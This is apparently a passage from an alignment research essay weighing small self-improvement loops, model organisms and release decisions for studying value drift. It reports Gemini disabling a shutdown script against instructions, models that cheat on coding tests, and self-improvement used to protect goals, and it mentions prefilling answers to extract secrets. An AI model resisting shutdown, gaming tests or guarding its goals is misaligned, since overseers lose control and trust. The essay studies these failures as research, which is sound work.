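Trying to persuade people can also conflict with trying to learn something, because a frightening demonstration is easier to make than an informative one. A chart of an agent going from cautious to reckless in ten rounds would impress an audience even if the judge was told to reward recklessness. A minister who later learned this would have reason to distrust the next chart. Researchers who want to influence policy should therefore report how much they did to induce the drift, how many judges they tried, and what happened when the loop picked answers at random.

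Some evidence suggests that governments take such work seriously. Golechha and colleagues used staff time at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, to check a company's result. That shows interest in the evidence, but it is far from a decision to restrict anything.

### What else the researchers could do

Small loops require few resources. *Value dynamics* took one researcher five weeks, and Anthropic wrote that a new demonstration can take as little as a day for someone with the right idea. Researchers without much computing power can use best-of-n, which imitates some of the effect of reinforcement learning. The larger drawback is that the people who run these experiments could be doing other safety research.

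Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, says it spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and improved their technical scores, but learned little about whether they could do what the team wanted. Nanda, who leads the team, explains its change of direction in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now bases its projects on tasks with measurable results on today's models. A good task is one where success would be strong evidence that the team had come closer to its real goal.

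The team is wary of using artificial model organisms for open-ended exploration, because researchers can easily spend months on quirks that no other model has. But it supports organisms built to show one specific property. A loop that tests whether doubling the spread doubles the drift would fit that description much better than a loop run to see what happens.

Experiments on real models can also give quick answers. Gemini sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about whether to finish its task or shut down. When they changed the prompt to put shutdown first, it always complied. This work required no artificial organism and hardly any equipment.

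The nearest equivalent for value drift would be to ask every released version of a company's model the same fixed questions. This avoids the question of whether a small loop resembles a large one. But so much changes between versions that nobody could tell whether the judge caused a shift. A small loop can separate the causes, so the two kinds of study work best together. Comparing released versions can show which values have shifted, and the loop can then test a possible cause.

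Supporters of artificial organisms reply that some techniques work only because current models aren't trained to recognize them. For example, a researcher can sometimes get a model to reveal a secret by writing the first words of its answer. Testing this technique on a small model trained to recognize it may teach researchers more about future systems than testing it on a larger model without that training.

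Other alignment researchers think both sides are aiming too low. They want a real theory of intelligence, and they argue that the field may never produce one if every project has to show how it will be useful within ten years. Newton and Darwin, they point out, couldn't have said in advance what their discoveries would be good for. Their opponents answer that nearly all progress comes in small steps, and that many partial measures could greatly reduce the danger without anyone solving alignment. Some add that open-ended curiosity drove much of the AI progress that created the danger.

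Loops are a reasonable compromise because the selection equations are already a modest theory. The experiments have also shown where that theory is incomplete. Nobody can yet predict how agreement will change during a run, and a theorist could work on that.

### Whether studying self-improvement speeds it up

Learning how to keep a self-improvement loop stable also teaches researchers something about building a better one. Pope's 2023 agenda discussed this problem. Systems that steer their own development might use that ability to reduce their biases, but also to become more capable or protect their current goals. Some researchers regard the capacity for self-improvement as a dangerous threshold. Others expect self-improvement to resemble ordinary machine-learning research and to speed up AI no more than it speeds up other fields.

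Pope and the other researchers gave three reasons to go ahead. Companies already had strong commercial motives to have models write and select training data, so most of the harm would probably happen anyway. The researchers expected curated data to bring steady gains each round, without a leap like the one from older language models to the transformer. They also promised to limit the circulation of any result that would significantly advance capabilities, or to withhold it.

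The first reason is stronger now than it was in 2023. AI companies already use their models throughout their own research, so a small academic loop is unlikely to give them the idea. The second reason is weaker, because those models now do far more than curate data, and we can infer little about automated research as a whole from the steady gains of data curation.

The argument that the work "would happen anyway" also leaves out when it would happen. If a safety researcher publishes a method two years before a company would have found it, those two years matter. The useful questions are how soon someone else would do the work and how much it would help capabilities compared with safety.

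The risk depends on what the work produces. Zhang's filter for mathematical solutions makes models better at mathematics, but a finding that an agent gambles 12 percentage points more often after ten rounds does not. Pope made a similar point about tools for finding unexpected changes after fine-tuning. Companies already measure the abilities they sell, so a tool that finds side effects should help safety more than it helps capabilities.

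It is hard to decide whether to publish methods that keep a judge honest, because safety researchers and developers want them for the same reason. Withholding such a method delays both groups and prevents other people from finding mistakes in it. Publishing is probably right if the method mainly reduces drift, but the promise in the 2023 agenda should apply if it mainly lets a loop improve for longer.

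### The danger of the models themselves

Some critics object to building misaligned models at all, comparing it to testing atomic bombs to prepare for nuclear proliferation. They worry most about giving such models long tasks in live environments, where the models could act on whatever they had learned.

Anthropic replied in 2023 that the models weren't capable enough to do serious harm. The best of them still failed a test of whether they could copy themselves and keep running without help. The researchers also planned only to fine-tune existing models, and they didn't expect this to make the models much more capable. Anthropic recommended doing the work early, with the smallest models that could show the failure being studied.

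The reply still holds for small loops. A four-billion-parameter agent that answers questions about coin tosses, with no tools or internet access, is hardly more dangerous than the model it started from, which anyone can download. The reply is much weaker now for larger loops, because it relied on what the best models of 2023 couldn't do. A pessimised run near the largest available size would be the most informative experiment of this kind and also the most dangerous, because a more capable model makes the run both more realistic and more dangerous.

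Anthropic also assumed in its reply that nobody would release the models publicly. Yudelson and Ivanov released all their trained models but kept the code for the training environments private, and Golechha and colleagues released some of their models. Publishing a model that cheats on coding tests lets others check the result, and the risk seems small. Releasing a very capable model that had learned to seek power would be reckless. Researchers should decide what to release before training begins, when they are less tempted to show off the result.

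### Which sceptics a better experiment could persuade

The supporter and the doubter disagree about how often small loops drift when large ones don't, a rate that a better experiment can lower. Because this is a disagreement about a fact, each should be able to name a result that would change their mind.

One way to test whether a drift mechanism carries over to a larger model is to publish a narrow forecast of that model's drift before running the experiment. Suppose the drift would land in the forecast range 80% of the time if the mechanism carries over and 20% of the time if it doesn't. A correct forecast would then have a likelihood ratio of 4, and someone who initially put the probability that the mechanism carries over at 50% should raise it to 80%.

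Researchers can still disagree about priorities whatever an experiment finds. In the safeguard example, an experiment that showed with certainty whether large loops drift would be worth 2 units. Someone who expects 2.5 units from spending the same weeks on theory should turn it down. Researchers may also disagree because they expect very capable AI at different times. Google DeepMind's team gives particular weight to work that would be useful if it arrives within two to five years. A researcher who expects to have several decades has time for a slower project.

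| The sceptic's position | Main disagreement | What might persuade them |
|---|---|---|
| Small loops drift for reasons of their own | Fact | A correct forecast for a larger model, using an ordinary judge and an agent with no planted taste for risk |
| A loop without drift proves little | Fact | A biased judge that does move the same agent, and agents that know how the loop will change them |
| The work will speed up self-improvement | Fact, and how much risk to accept | A design that measures values without making the agent more capable, with an agreed rule on what to publish |
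| Misaligned models are too dangerous to build | Fact, and how much risk to accept | Small agents with no tools or internet access, and a decision on release before training |
| Real models would teach more | Mostly priority | A company's own judge, and a value that has already shifted between its released models |
| Only a deep theory will help | Priority | A test between two theories that predict different drift |

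The last row is the hardest. A theorist might welcome the test and still think that someone else should run it.
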